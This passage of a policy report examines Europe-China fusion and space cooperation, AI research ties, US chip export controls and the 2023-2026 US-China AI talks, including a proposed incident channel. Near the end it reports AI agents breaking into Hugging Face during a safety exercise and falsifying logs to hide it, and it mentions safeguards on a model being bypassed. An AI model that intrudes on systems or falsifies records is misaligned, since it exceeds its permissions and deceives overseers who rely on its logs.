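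Some of ITER's trouble comes from how its members share the work. Every country wanted to make critical components, so six members make magnets and three make parts of the exhaust system. Michel Claessens, who has studied ITER, considers this a poor way to divide manufacturing. The arrangement gave every government something to show for its money but made the reactor harder to build.

China has moved faster at home. ECNS's *Fusion energy drive entering a decisive phase* (2026) reports that officials and companies there expect about 10 billion yuan ($1.37 billion) of fusion procurement in 2026, across more than 120 projects. BEST is supposed to produce more fusion power than it consumes, and to demonstrate electricity generation, by around 2030, while ITER is due to begin research operations in 2034. The Chinese date comes from an industry conference, and fusion projects have often missed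 such dates, but China could plausibly reach these goals first.

Bécoulet's account gives some support to the view that Europe helped to train a competitor. *Recalibrating the EU's research and innovation engagement with China*, by MERICS, a German research institute on China, argues more broadly that Europeans are often less well prepared than their Chinese counterparts when they negotiate research partnerships, and let the Chinese side set the agenda. By contrast, *European science should be a bridge to China, not a wall* (Wyss, 2025) cites ITER as a reason to keep working with China and argues that scientific progress in one country benefits the rest.

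That charge is too strong, because learning was part of the agreement for every member. An EU research notice, CORDIS's *European Fusion Industry Platform and preparation for a Public-Private Partnership*, acknowledges that Europe's own skill in building tokamaks came mainly from ITER and other publicly funded machines. China then used its experience to build a series of new domestic reactors, while Europe put most of its effort into ITER. Those choices probably explain more of China's speed than anything it learned from Europeans.

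### Fusion becomes a strategic industry

Governments and investors now treat fusion as a race. Private investment has reached about €13 billion worldwide, with more than 85 per cent of it in the United States and China and about 5 per cent in the EU, according to the European Fusion Association's *Europäische Fusionsindustrie stärkt gemeinsame Stimme*. The association lobbies for more European support, but its figures come from Fusion for Energy. China's state nuclear corporation, CNNC, set up a dedicated company, China Fusion Energy, in 2025. China aims for commercial fusion by 2050, according to World Nuclear News' *China sets out fusion progress, collaboration opportunities* (2026).

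The EU published its first fusion strategy on 2 December 2026. The European Commission's *First EU Fusion Strategy seeks to deliver a Moonshot ambition* (2026) sets out the goal of being first to commercialise fusion. The strategy includes plans for two test facilities, one using magnets and one using lasers, which interested EU states would pay for and build in parallel with ITER. The Commission also links fusion to Europe's "strategic autonomy".

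None of this has ended the work with China. The EU will continue to contribute to ITER, according to dpa-AFX's *European Commission Presents EU Path To Accelerate Development Of Fusion Energy*. Global Times' *China invites global partners to deepen fusion engineering cooperation toward practical applications* reports that in September 2026 ITER signed a memorandum of cooperation with China Fusion Energy, and CNNC invited foreign scientists to apply for experiments on HL-3. A memorandum commits its signatories to little, but they signed this one while countries were competing to develop fusion.

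### SMILE, a smaller case from space

Europe and China also kept working together in space after the Galileo quarrel. SMILE, a joint satellite of ESA and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, studies how Earth's magnetic field responds to the solar wind, the stream of charged particles from the Sun. A European Vega-C rocket launched it from French Guiana on 19 May 2026, according to ESA's *Smile launch highlights* (2026).

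The partners divided the work on the satellite into large pieces. China built most of the instruments and the platform, which provides power and steering. Europe supplied the X-ray camera, the module that carries the cameras, and the rocket. Engineers assembled and tested the whole satellite at ESA's technical centre in the Netherlands between November 2024 and September 2025, according to ESA's *Smile approved for launch in spring 2026*. A joint team managed the mission, and the partners reviewed the finished satellite together before shipping it to the launch site.

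This division probably limited how much sensitive technology the partners had to share. Each side needed to know the size, weight, power supply and data connections of the other's equipment, but much less about how it was made. Europe also kept control of the rocket, the part of the mission most obviously related to military technology.

### How the three projects compare

| Feature | Galileo | ITER | SMILE |
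|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from military use | Small: the same satellites carry an encrypted government signal | Large for magnetic fusion | Large for the measurements, smaller for the rocket |
| Clarity of rights | Vague "partnership", with no stated votes | Votes, licences and secrecy rules in the treaty | Joint management and joint reviews |
| Divisible work | Equipment yes, the encrypted service no | Yes, by component, at a cost in efficiency | Yes, by platform, instruments and rocket |
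| Symmetry of skill | Europe well ahead | Europe ahead at first, China now a leader | Both sides able to build major parts |
| Cost of leaving | Three months' notice | Construction share still owed | Probably the loss of the mission |

Equal skill is at most a partial explanation for why fusion cooperation has lasted longer. China was behind Europe when it joined both Galileo and ITER, but only China's partnership in Galileo broke down, while ITER continued through the years when the partners were unequal. Equal skill may still make a partnership more rewarding, as the plan for BEST suggests.

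Fusion's distance from military use probably mattered more. ITER has no equivalent of Galileo's encrypted signal, though fusion research does have some military relevance. Tritium, one of ITER's fuels, is also used in nuclear weapons, and weapons laboratories use laser fusion to study how warheads behave. Cooperating with China may therefore be harder on Europe's planned laser facility than on its magnetic one.

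Russia's membership in ITER tests whether clear rights and disruptive exits help a partnership last. Russian engineers still work there despite the invasion of Ukraine, which has damaged Russia's relations with Europe far more than any dispute has damaged China's. ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, told The Economist that no member's contribution is indispensable but that finding a replacement can cause delays. Expelling Russia would have hurt the remaining members, and Russia would have gained little by leaving. By contrast, Europe could continue Galileo without China's money or parts when China lost its seat in the project.

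### Did it last only because there was nothing to sell?

A simpler explanation is that fusion partners had no product to compete over. Europe hoped to earn money from Galileo within a few years, whereas commercial fusion was decades away. SMILE also fits this explanation because it is a scientific mission with nothing to sell. If this explanation is right, cooperation should weaken as commercial fusion gets closer.

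New projects partly support this explanation. The EU wants its own member states to build the next facilities, and China is paying for BEST itself. CNNC has proposed a "world fusion engineering alliance", but there is no sign yet of another treaty like ITER's, under which members share the costs and have a right to the results.

ITER's members are still building the reactor together while their governments and companies race to sell fusion power, so fusion's distance from the market does not fully explain why the cooperation has lasted. The 2006 treaty also included rules for commercial licences. The negotiators could probably agree on those rules because fusion was still far from commercial use and nobody yet knew whose inventions would be valuable. The treaty then gave the members reasons to stay when fusion became more valuable.

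This conclusion rests on only a couple of years of open competition. Cooperation would face a harder test if BEST generates electricity around 2030, because China would then need ITER less and its rivals would be keener to get Chinese technology. A member with a profitable invention might also resent having to license it.

AI companies already have products to sell, so governments could not negotiate over AI as calmly as they did over fusion in 2006. They would have a better chance of doing so with safety work that has little commercial value, and would be wise to agree on who owns the results before the work becomes profitable.

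## How did technology transfer damage trust over AI?

AI researchers in China and the West had no treaty like ITER's, whose members agreed on who would own their inventions before they built anything. The researchers published papers together, usually without a formal agreement between their institutions, and for years few officials minded. Once armies and companies began to depend on AI, Western governments began to see some of this openness as a leak of technology. They restricted what technology China could get, and Chinese officials took the restrictions as proof that the West wanted to hold their country back.

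### Who worked with whom

American and Chinese researchers co-wrote 64,325 AI publications between 2010 and 2021, according to a database cited in MERICS's *AI entanglements*. That is nearly three times as many as the next most productive pair, American and British researchers. In AI safety research, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for Americans, and Bucknall and colleagues found that it has kept that position since.

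These counts measure how much contact there was, but not which way the knowledge went. A joint paper might describe an idea from Beijing that an American laboratory tested, or the work of a Chinese doctoral student in California. The movement of knowledge is easier to trace at Microsoft Research Asia, Microsoft's laboratory in China. Some of what Microsoft paid for there reached Chinese industry through the laboratory's first head, who later founded a Chinese AI company. But AI developers around the world now use the laboratory's residual networks.

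A neural network passes data through a stack of layers. In 2015, networks beyond a certain depth performed worse, contrary to engineers' expectations, because training could no longer adjust all the layers well. Kaiming He's team at the laboratory added shortcuts that carry the data entering a block of layers around the block and add it to the result. If x is that data and F(x) is what the block computes, the output is x + F(x). The block then has to learn only the change it should make, called the "residual". If no change would help, it can learn to make F(x) close to zero and pass the data on almost unchanged. With these shortcuts, engineers could train networks more than a hundred layers deep.

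Researchers in China, employed by an American company, made the discovery and published the design, so any company could use it for free. American AI developers probably gained as much from it as Chinese developers did. It is hard to say which country transferred technology to the other.

Views of such a partnership can change over time, as they did with the French-Chinese laboratory LIAMA. The French computing institute Inria and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded it in 1997, partly to encourage Chinese scientists to publish abroad. At its peak it connected 18 laboratories. The Chinese institute is now a world leader in AI and has extensive partnerships with the police, some of which led to commercial systems for recognising faces, irises and palm prints. MERICS doubts that officials would approve a joint biometrics project with the institute today. LIAMA's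 last reported activities were in 2019. Nobody seems to have broken an agreement, but the weak partner the French had set out to help became strong and gained customers they disliked.

### What the European papers show

MERICS found 36,951 English-language AI papers from 2017 to 2022 that had at least one author at an institution in mainland China or Hong Kong and at least one in the EU, Britain, Norway or Switzerland. The yearly number more than doubled between 2017 and 2021, and these joint papers rose from about 5 to about 10 per cent of Europe's AI output. Their share of China's English-language output rose only from 6 to 8 per cent, because Chinese scientists were also publishing many more papers without European co-authors.

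British institutions produced about a sixth of Europe's AI papers but took part in almost half of its joint papers with China. In 2021, 21 per cent of British AI papers had a Chinese co-author, up from 11 per cent in 2017. Over the same period, only about 3 per cent of China's English-language AI papers had a British co-author. MERICS suggests that Britain may be coming to depend on Chinese talent. Part of the gap exists because Britain publishes fewer papers than China, so the same joint papers make up a larger share of its output. Even so, losing a fifth of its AI research would be a large loss for Britain.

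China also contributed money and expertise to this research. About half of the papers disclosed their funding, and 80 per cent of those had Chinese funding, most of it from government programmes. MERICS also found that European-Chinese papers were especially common in computer vision, a subject in which China leads, so European scientists were learning from their partners.

### The Western complaints

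The most common complaint in Europe is that some Chinese research partners work for the Chinese military. MERICS found that 16,386 papers, 44 per cent of its collection, had a co-author at an institution that the military controls or has close ties to. These institutions include the "Seven Sons of National Defence", nominally civilian universities that supply research and staff to the Chinese arms industry.

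The 44 per cent figure overstates the danger, because scientists at these universities also write papers about medicine and the environment. MERICS searched the papers for keywords linked to surveillance, cybersecurity and military uses, then checked which ones had a partner with a worrying record in the same area. It found joint work on target tracking and biometric recognition. In 2022 a researcher at the German military's university in Munich wrote a study with colleagues at the Chinese military's Information Engineering University. They used machine learning to extract data from images taken from the air or space, which is one step towards automated targeting. In 2021 a researcher at the University of Huddersfield co-wrote a paper on detecting "abnormalities" of behaviour in surveillance video. The Chinese co-authors' university runs joint laboratories with China's police ministry.

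These papers are stronger evidence of poor judgement than of harm. Chinese officers can read a published paper whether or not a European helped to write it. A co-author may also pass on know-how during the research, but MERICS concedes that nobody can quantify how much moved in either direction. The keyword search also has limits. For instance, MERICS left Tsinghua University out of its risk assessment, although Tsinghua does important military AI research and trains military students.

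The angriest complaints in the United States are about chips. American export controls bar companies from selling the most advanced AI chips to China without a licence, and officials say that smugglers bring them in through other countries. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that several agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed, a customer of the chip designer Nvidia, on a list of companies suspected of such smuggling. A senator demanded to know why the Commerce Department had done nothing after a classified warning about Megaspeed that May, according to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026). Because the warning is classified, the public has to rely on officials' accounts for much of this.

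Chinese companies have also rented American chips in foreign data centres. The older American rules mainly covered the shipment of chips and largely left remote use alone. Unlike a smuggler, a Chinese company that rented computing power in Malaysia could therefore fairly say that it had found a gap in the rules and not broken them. American officials still often treat renting and smuggling as parts of one problem.

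The newest complaint is about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains some of the other's abilities. A developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers, without needing the strong model's weights, the numbers that make up the model itself. AI companies routinely do this with their own models, often to make a smaller and cheaper version. The American charge of September 2026 was that six Chinese firms had distilled American models on a large scale and without permission. China denied it.

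The distillation charge is difficult for outsiders to settle. A company can see which accounts sent it questions and how many they sent, but it can't see what customers did with the answers. Similar answers from a Chinese and an American model suggest distillation, but the internet now contains so much AI-written text that some resemblance could arise by accident. The best evidence would be the companies' account records, which they have commercial reasons to keep private.

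### The Chinese complaints

Chinese officials reject the security argument for the American controls. In June 2026, commerce ministry spokesperson He Yongqian said that the United States had repeatedly abused export controls "under the pretext of national security", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). She was responding to an earlier attempt to close loopholes in the chip rules.

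One long-standing grievance is the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. The department added Huawei in 2019 and then added several of China's best-known AI companies, including SenseTime and iFlytek, over their part in the surveillance of Muslims in Xinjiang. MERICS says iFlytek does have a record of building repressive monitoring tools for the police. But no court hears the case before a company is listed, and the effects spread beyond American suppliers. One European firm told MERICS that it no longer works with any Chinese university on the list, although no European law requires this.

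The China Initiative gave Chinese scientists in America a more personal grievance. The US Justice Department began this campaign against economic espionage and trade-secret theft in November 2018, but many of its cases against academics turned out to be about undisclosed Chinese jobs or grants. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a few months later. Other defendants were guilty. The department ended the programme in February 2022 and admitted that the programme had helped to create a perception of bias. Hu and Chen did not work mainly on AI, but any Chinese-born computer scientist could conclude from their cases that a mistake on a form might lead to an arrest.

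#### The order to cut off foreigners

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Because the company could not easily check its users' nationality, it switched both models off for everyone. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first time the US is known to have used export controls on a specific frontier model (one of the most capable of its time).

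The government did not explain its concern in detail, but Anthropic understood that somebody had found a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping hackers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the method had turned up only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic has a commercial interest in defending its product. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the export controls on 30 June.

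The order did not single out China, and it hit America's allies at least as hard. The European Commission had been using Mythos 5, and its access was still undecided at the start of July, according to *Mythos and the fight over America's most powerful AI* (The Standard, 2026). But the order gave Chinese critics a strong argument, because Washington had shown that it could cut off a model overnight on grounds of nationality alone. No foreign government can switch off an open model once users have downloaded its weights, and Lo argued in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI* (2026) that the ban drew the world's attention to China's open-source alternatives.

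Chinese state media already distrusted Anthropic. On 14 May, the company had published a policy paper urging Washington to take tougher measures against Chinese AI. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) objected that Anthropic should have called for dialogue and cooperation. This distrust could affect any later joint work, because Anthropic's safety researchers are among those China would most likely meet.

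#### The November chip rule

The US rule of 16 November 2026 was a response to Chinese companies renting chips abroad. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will give companies based in China, or their foreign subsidiaries, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The largest AI developers train their models on many times that number.

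Suppose a Norwegian data centre orders 2,000 H100s and plans to rent 1,000 to the Singapore branch of a Chinese company. The supplier now needs a licence, because the branch's parent company is in China and 1,000 chips are over the limit. The data centre can't avoid this by splitting the chips between two linked sites or renting them out through a middleman. If it buys the chips for Norwegian customers and takes on the Chinese one later, it must apply for permission itself, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. If it refuses to tell the supplier who its customers are, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

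According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), officials will consider applications case by case rather than impose a complete ban. Data centres that already have such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days or face future export restrictions. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. But it requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt in these countries if they report regularly on their chips.

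Washington issued the rule three days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen. China's foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion" and accused Washington of interfering with trade and scientific cooperation between China and other countries (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion*, 2026). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the presidents had agreed and threatened countermeasures, but also asked for talks (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

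The complaint about interference has some merit, because the rule governs what a Norwegian company may do with equipment it already owns, for a customer that is breaking no Norwegian law. Washington replies that banning the sale of a chip to a Chinese company is pointless if the company can still use that chip over the internet. Both arguments are reasonable, which is part of why the dispute keeps growing. Sales controls gave Chinese firms a reason to rent access to chips instead, which led Washington to seek wider controls. China may now respond with its own measures.

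### How Europe and others narrowed their ties

Europe has responded mainly by restricting access to research money. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, has a budget of about €93.5 billion over seven years and was once largely open to Chinese partners. In 2023 the EU excluded Chinese institutions from close-to-market projects, which develop prototypes and products. In November 2025 it barred Chinese universities from about half of the programme, as Science|Business reports.

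The draft of the 2025 rules closed three areas to Chinese organisations: health, civil security, and a combined area for digital technology, industry and space, according to *The EU realpolitik turn in research cooperation with China* (2025), an analysis by CEIAS, a Slovak institute for Asian studies. The draft also excluded European organisations under Chinese control from sensitive subjects such as AI, and barred the Seven Sons from the whole programme. Culture, climate and energy, and agriculture stayed open, but most AI research falls in the closed areas.

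A Chinese laboratory may still be able to join some projects as an "associated partner", which takes part in the research but usually must bring its own funding. The Next Web's *The EU's strategic rebalancing of research partnerships with China* (2026) predicts that this will change the incentives to work together. Chinese funders already paid for many joint AI papers, so losing European grants may matter less to Chinese laboratories than losing a place in the programme's large European teams. The new rules at least state in advance who is excluded, which the Galileo agreement never did.

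The EU and China have also been trying to agree on a roadmap for science and technology, but as of February 2026 they were still deadlocked. The EU wanted better protection for European companies' inventions and fairer access to Chinese public contracts. These complaints are commercial and would remain even if every military worry disappeared.

Some national governments have gone further. Robert-Jan Smits, a former head of the European Commission's research department, told Science|Business that the appointment of Chinese researchers in the Netherlands "has almost come to a halt". Britain requires Chinese nationals, among others, to obtain security clearance before studying or researching certain sensitive subjects. Its science minister visited Beijing in November 2025 to discuss working together, but sensitive research remained excluded. Since 2024, Canada has refused federal grants for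 research in sensitive fields, including AI, if anyone on the team is affiliated with an organisation on a government list of military and security institutions.

The trend could still reverse in some countries. In January 2026 President Trump threatened to seize Greenland, a Danish territory, and some Europeans began to ask whether the United States was the safer partner. That month the Technical University of Munich signed a wider agreement with Tsinghua. The university already had 1,348 joint AI papers with Chinese partners in the MERICS data, by far the most of any German university. Antonia Hmaidi, who studies Chinese technology at MERICS, would welcome new links if both sides shared their inventions, but thinks it would be "terrible" to return to the old terms, which let China pick whichever partners were useful to it.

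### How a university checks a project

Universities have to decide case by case whether a project is safe, a process known as research security. Suppose a radiology group in Germany wants to work with a Chinese university on software that finds small tumours in medical scans. The German group would supply the scans, and the Chinese university would design the software and send a doctoral student for a year.

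The university would begin with the subject and ask whether anyone could misuse the results. The finished tumour detector has no obvious military use, but MERICS points out that the computer-vision techniques that spot cancerous cells can also pick out the facial features of an ethnic group. A reviewer would probably record a modest risk and move on to the partner.

The decision often depends on who the partner is. The university checks the partner institution and each scientist against sanctions lists and looks for links to the military or police. A medical school with no such links would probably pass, while one of the Seven Sons would probably fail even if the project were harmless. Tsinghua would be a hard case because it has both excellent medical researchers and military researchers.

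The next step is to check the export-control lists. An American university would consult the Commerce Department's list, which includes items such as encryption software, and a German one would consult the EU's list of dual-use goods. The tumour software would probably need no licence under EU rules, because the EU list mostly covers hardware and EU controls exempt basic research. However, authorities can still stop a project whose software is on no list. In one such case, a national authority told a European university to stop a project with a Chinese defence university because the AI software might have military uses.

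The draft Horizon rules close health research to Chinese institutions, so the German group would have to look for a national grant or ask the Chinese university to fund its own share of the work. If the project can still go ahead, the German university might approve it on conditions. It could limit the visiting student's access on the hospital's network to the anonymised scans, and require the team to publish its method in full.

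This procedure depends on people who know what to look for. A compliance officer told MERICS that scientists at the officer's university routinely did "clearly dual-use" AI research with military-linked partners, and that most of this research was too applied to count as basic research. Another weakness, according to Bucknall and colleagues, is that few of these checks consider the details of the technology. A reviewer can investigate a Chinese professor's employer thoroughly without asking whether the proposed safety technique would also make an AI model more capable.

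### What does screening cost?

Screening can work with little effort. MERICS describes a mathematician who was about to invite a Chinese researcher to collaborate on target-recognition algorithms. The Chinese researcher worked on killer drones, and the mathematician dropped the idea after taking security advice. A European specialist in speech recognition did the same after iFlytek approached them. Both scientists got the right information in time, without a general ban on Chinese partners.

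Broad exclusions do more harm, though the evidence is indirect. Other scientists cite European-Chinese AI papers more often than papers by Europeans alone, which suggests that Europe would lose some of its better work if these collaborations ended. However, scientists who attract foreign partners may have been stronger to begin with. Teams also have to spend more time on legal advice and on arranging their partnerships to fit the rules. The Next Web warns that Chinese and Western science could drift into separate systems, but nobody has yet measured this.

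Some of the lost work would be on AI safety. Siemens opened an AI laboratory in Beijing in 2019, its first outside Germany, and studies safe and responsible AI there with Chinese partners. The company now has to vet those partners more carefully and has trouble buying chips because of American controls. MERICS warns that if Siemens closed the laboratory, it would lose its chance to influence how Chinese engineers approach these issues.

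## What have the two sides agreed on AI so far?

The American and Chinese governments began talking about AI while officials were reducing contact between Chinese and Western laboratories. Between November 2023 and November 2026, the two governments made several statements of principle but set up very few working arrangements. The table lists statements and arrangements separately because a statement changes little until someone is responsible for carrying it out.

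| Meeting | What the governments said | What they set up |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | AI could cause catastrophic harm | More international summits, but nothing between the two countries |
| Geneva, May 2024 | No joint text | One meeting of officials |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The two governments should talk about AI | A dialogue, which first met in September |
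| Washington, September 2026 | AI has risks and benefits that both should discuss | A further session due by November, and an incident channel still to be built |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | AI must stay under human control | Nothing announced |

### From Bletchley to the nuclear statement

At a summit that Britain held in November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, agreeing that the most capable AI models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) cites the declaration as a sign that concern about AI had reached the highest levels of government. The follow-up summits did less to bring the United States and China together. China did not sign the ministerial statement in Seoul in May 2024, and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement in February 2025, which China signed.

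President Biden and President Xi met in California two weeks after Bletchley and agreed that their officials should discuss AI safety. The officials met in Geneva the following May. Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation, described the meeting in WBOI's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026). He found the Chinese delegates professional and courteous, but thought they had chosen to "play for geopolitical advantage" rather than take the risks seriously.

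The Los Angeles Times reported that the Chinese delegation in Geneva soon turned to export controls. A Chinese official could reasonably want to discuss a ban on the chips that AI runs on before anything else. The two sides had no agreed agenda that might have settled whether the topic belonged in the talks, since the purpose of the meeting was to draw one up.

In Lima that November, the presidents did affirm "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). It's fairly clear which decision the statement covers, but it leaves open what AI may do earlier, for example whether a model may analyse the radar data that convinces a president that missiles are coming. The two governments set up no procedure for checking each other's compliance.

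### Beijing and the move to the trade negotiators

AI came up again when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to the Chinese foreign ministry, the two presidents agreed to hold government talks on AI. In July, officials were planning to hold the first session in September, before Xi's visit to Washington, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

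A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that trade negotiators were now coordinating the AI talks, which diplomats and science officials had run in the first round. It calls the change practical because the trade teams already met often and had a stable channel. It also expects the AI talks to lean towards trade matters such as export controls. The new arrangement probably makes the meetings more regular, but also makes it harder to keep safety separate from export controls, the subject on which the Geneva talks stalled.

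Neither side trusted the other's reasons for talking. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators believed Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race. China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones. The same commentators expected Washington to tighten its controls further, which it did in November.

### What the two governments said in September

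The weekend before the Washington summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks, and the American side proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the first AI dialogue was part of those talks.

The presidents then met in Washington. According to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House released a fact sheet listing the outcomes. The Chinese government published its own account, which differs from the fact sheet in several ways.

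The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange by November 2026, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese account of the presidents' meeting is less specific. In the passages War on the Rocks quotes, the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", which "must be kept under human control". Those passages mention no date or channel, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced a channel. Beijing's emphasis on "misuse and abuse" suggests people using AI badly, while a channel for incidents is at least as much for systems that malfunction on their own.

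The two sides also disagree about what to call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The passages of the Chinese account that War on the Rocks quotes use only "AI".

AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human, but the White House uses it differently. In a dispute, a Chinese official could argue that a channel for "SI incidents" does not cover an ordinary AI agent that breaks into a website. Galileo's negotiators similarly left "partnership" undefined. A one-sentence definition of "superintelligence" would easily fix the problem.

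### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

Bessent gave more detail about the plans in a speech on 10 November to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a private American organisation. He said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it quotes him directly. His statement is the closest either government has come to proposing technical work on AI safety, but it was only an expectation, and he did not say whether government testers or companies would exchange the practices. He also said that the two countries "are establishing" the incident channel, so it was not finished at the time of the speech.

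The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters report republished by AsiaOne, 2026).

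It is less clear that Xi agreed to it, because his reported words are compatible with Bessent's but don't confirm them. Global Times, citing the state news agency, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It doesn't mention military decisions. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism.

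Bessent also seems to have described two rules, one stricter than the other. Some warships have guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor would react too slowly. Putting AI in control of such a gun would break a rule that humans take part in "any" military decision, but perhaps not a rule about "major" actions. An officer could also count as "involved" merely by approving forty targets in a few minutes because a computer recommended them. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, writes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The nuclear statement of 2024 covered far fewer decisions, but its wording was clearer and both governments had endorsed it.

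The evidence is weaker for a second supposed result of the summit, an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) uses the phrase without attributing it to anyone. Trump said at a press conference that he and Xi would implement some "joint guardrails", and he told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). He didn't say what the guardrails were. At the same summit, he told the other leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI. These positions could be consistent if he wants only the two leading countries to write the rules, but the agreement on "minimum guardrails" should be treated as unconfirmed.

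It is also unconfirmed whether the dialogue's session due by November took place. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, and officials might count that as the session. But neither Reuters nor Global Times mentions a separate session in its report on the summit.

A related military working group, on crisis communication, did meet on time. US and Chinese defence officials held its first meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The two governments had promised in September to finish a memorandum on the subject. The group is not specifically about AI, but its members would probably hear about a misunderstanding over an autonomous drone before the Treasury did.

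Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit of large economies on 14 and 15 December, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* lists AI as one of the summit's three main themes, but the American hosts have presented it as a matter of innovation. The hosts have been cutting back the agenda and did not invite the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, as Digi24's *SUA simplifică agenda summitului G20 și nu îi invită pe șefii FMI* (2026) reports. Trade is also urgent for the two presidents because their tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), so AI may get little of their time. Since the trade teams run the AI talks, a collapse of the truce could interrupt the AI talks too.

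### What the incident channel would need

The usual model is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987, which are still open day and night. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) thinks the American and Chinese presidents could follow this model if they avoid its limitations.

The centres mostly send routine notices, such as advance warning of a missile test. This gives the staff practice and means that a message from the other side is not in itself alarming. But a missile launch is easy to define, and the government that sends the warning has planned the launch, whereas a government may not know that a company's AI agent has escaped from a test.

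For this reason Paul Triolo, the consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need a domestic system that requires its large AI companies to report serious incidents. Even the company may not know everything about an incident. In 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide this by falsifying logs. An official who relied on those logs could have unknowingly sent another government a false report.

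The two governments would then need a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo's trigger, an agent's unauthorised access to websites, would catch incidents early but might produce too many notices to read. Kyle Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. That would produce fewer notices, but a warning might arrive after the damage. Melanie Sisson, his colleague at the Brookings Institution, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. The channel seems much better suited to accidents, because a government that had ordered an attack would not report it. Sisson also says that both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems, so the channel would need at least two levels of urgency.

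The channel also needs people who can respond at any hour. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, either in the existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. The trade officials who negotiated the channel would be a poor choice, since the first questions are likely to be about technical details such as network addresses.

Deciding what to include in a notice is probably the hardest part. Guest and Williams describe two dangers in talking to a rival about AI: passing on information about how to build more dangerous systems, and unintentionally revealing how capable a country's AI is or where it is weak. A good incident report could easily do both, since it covers what a model managed to do and which defences failed to stop it.

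#### A runaway agent in a hospital

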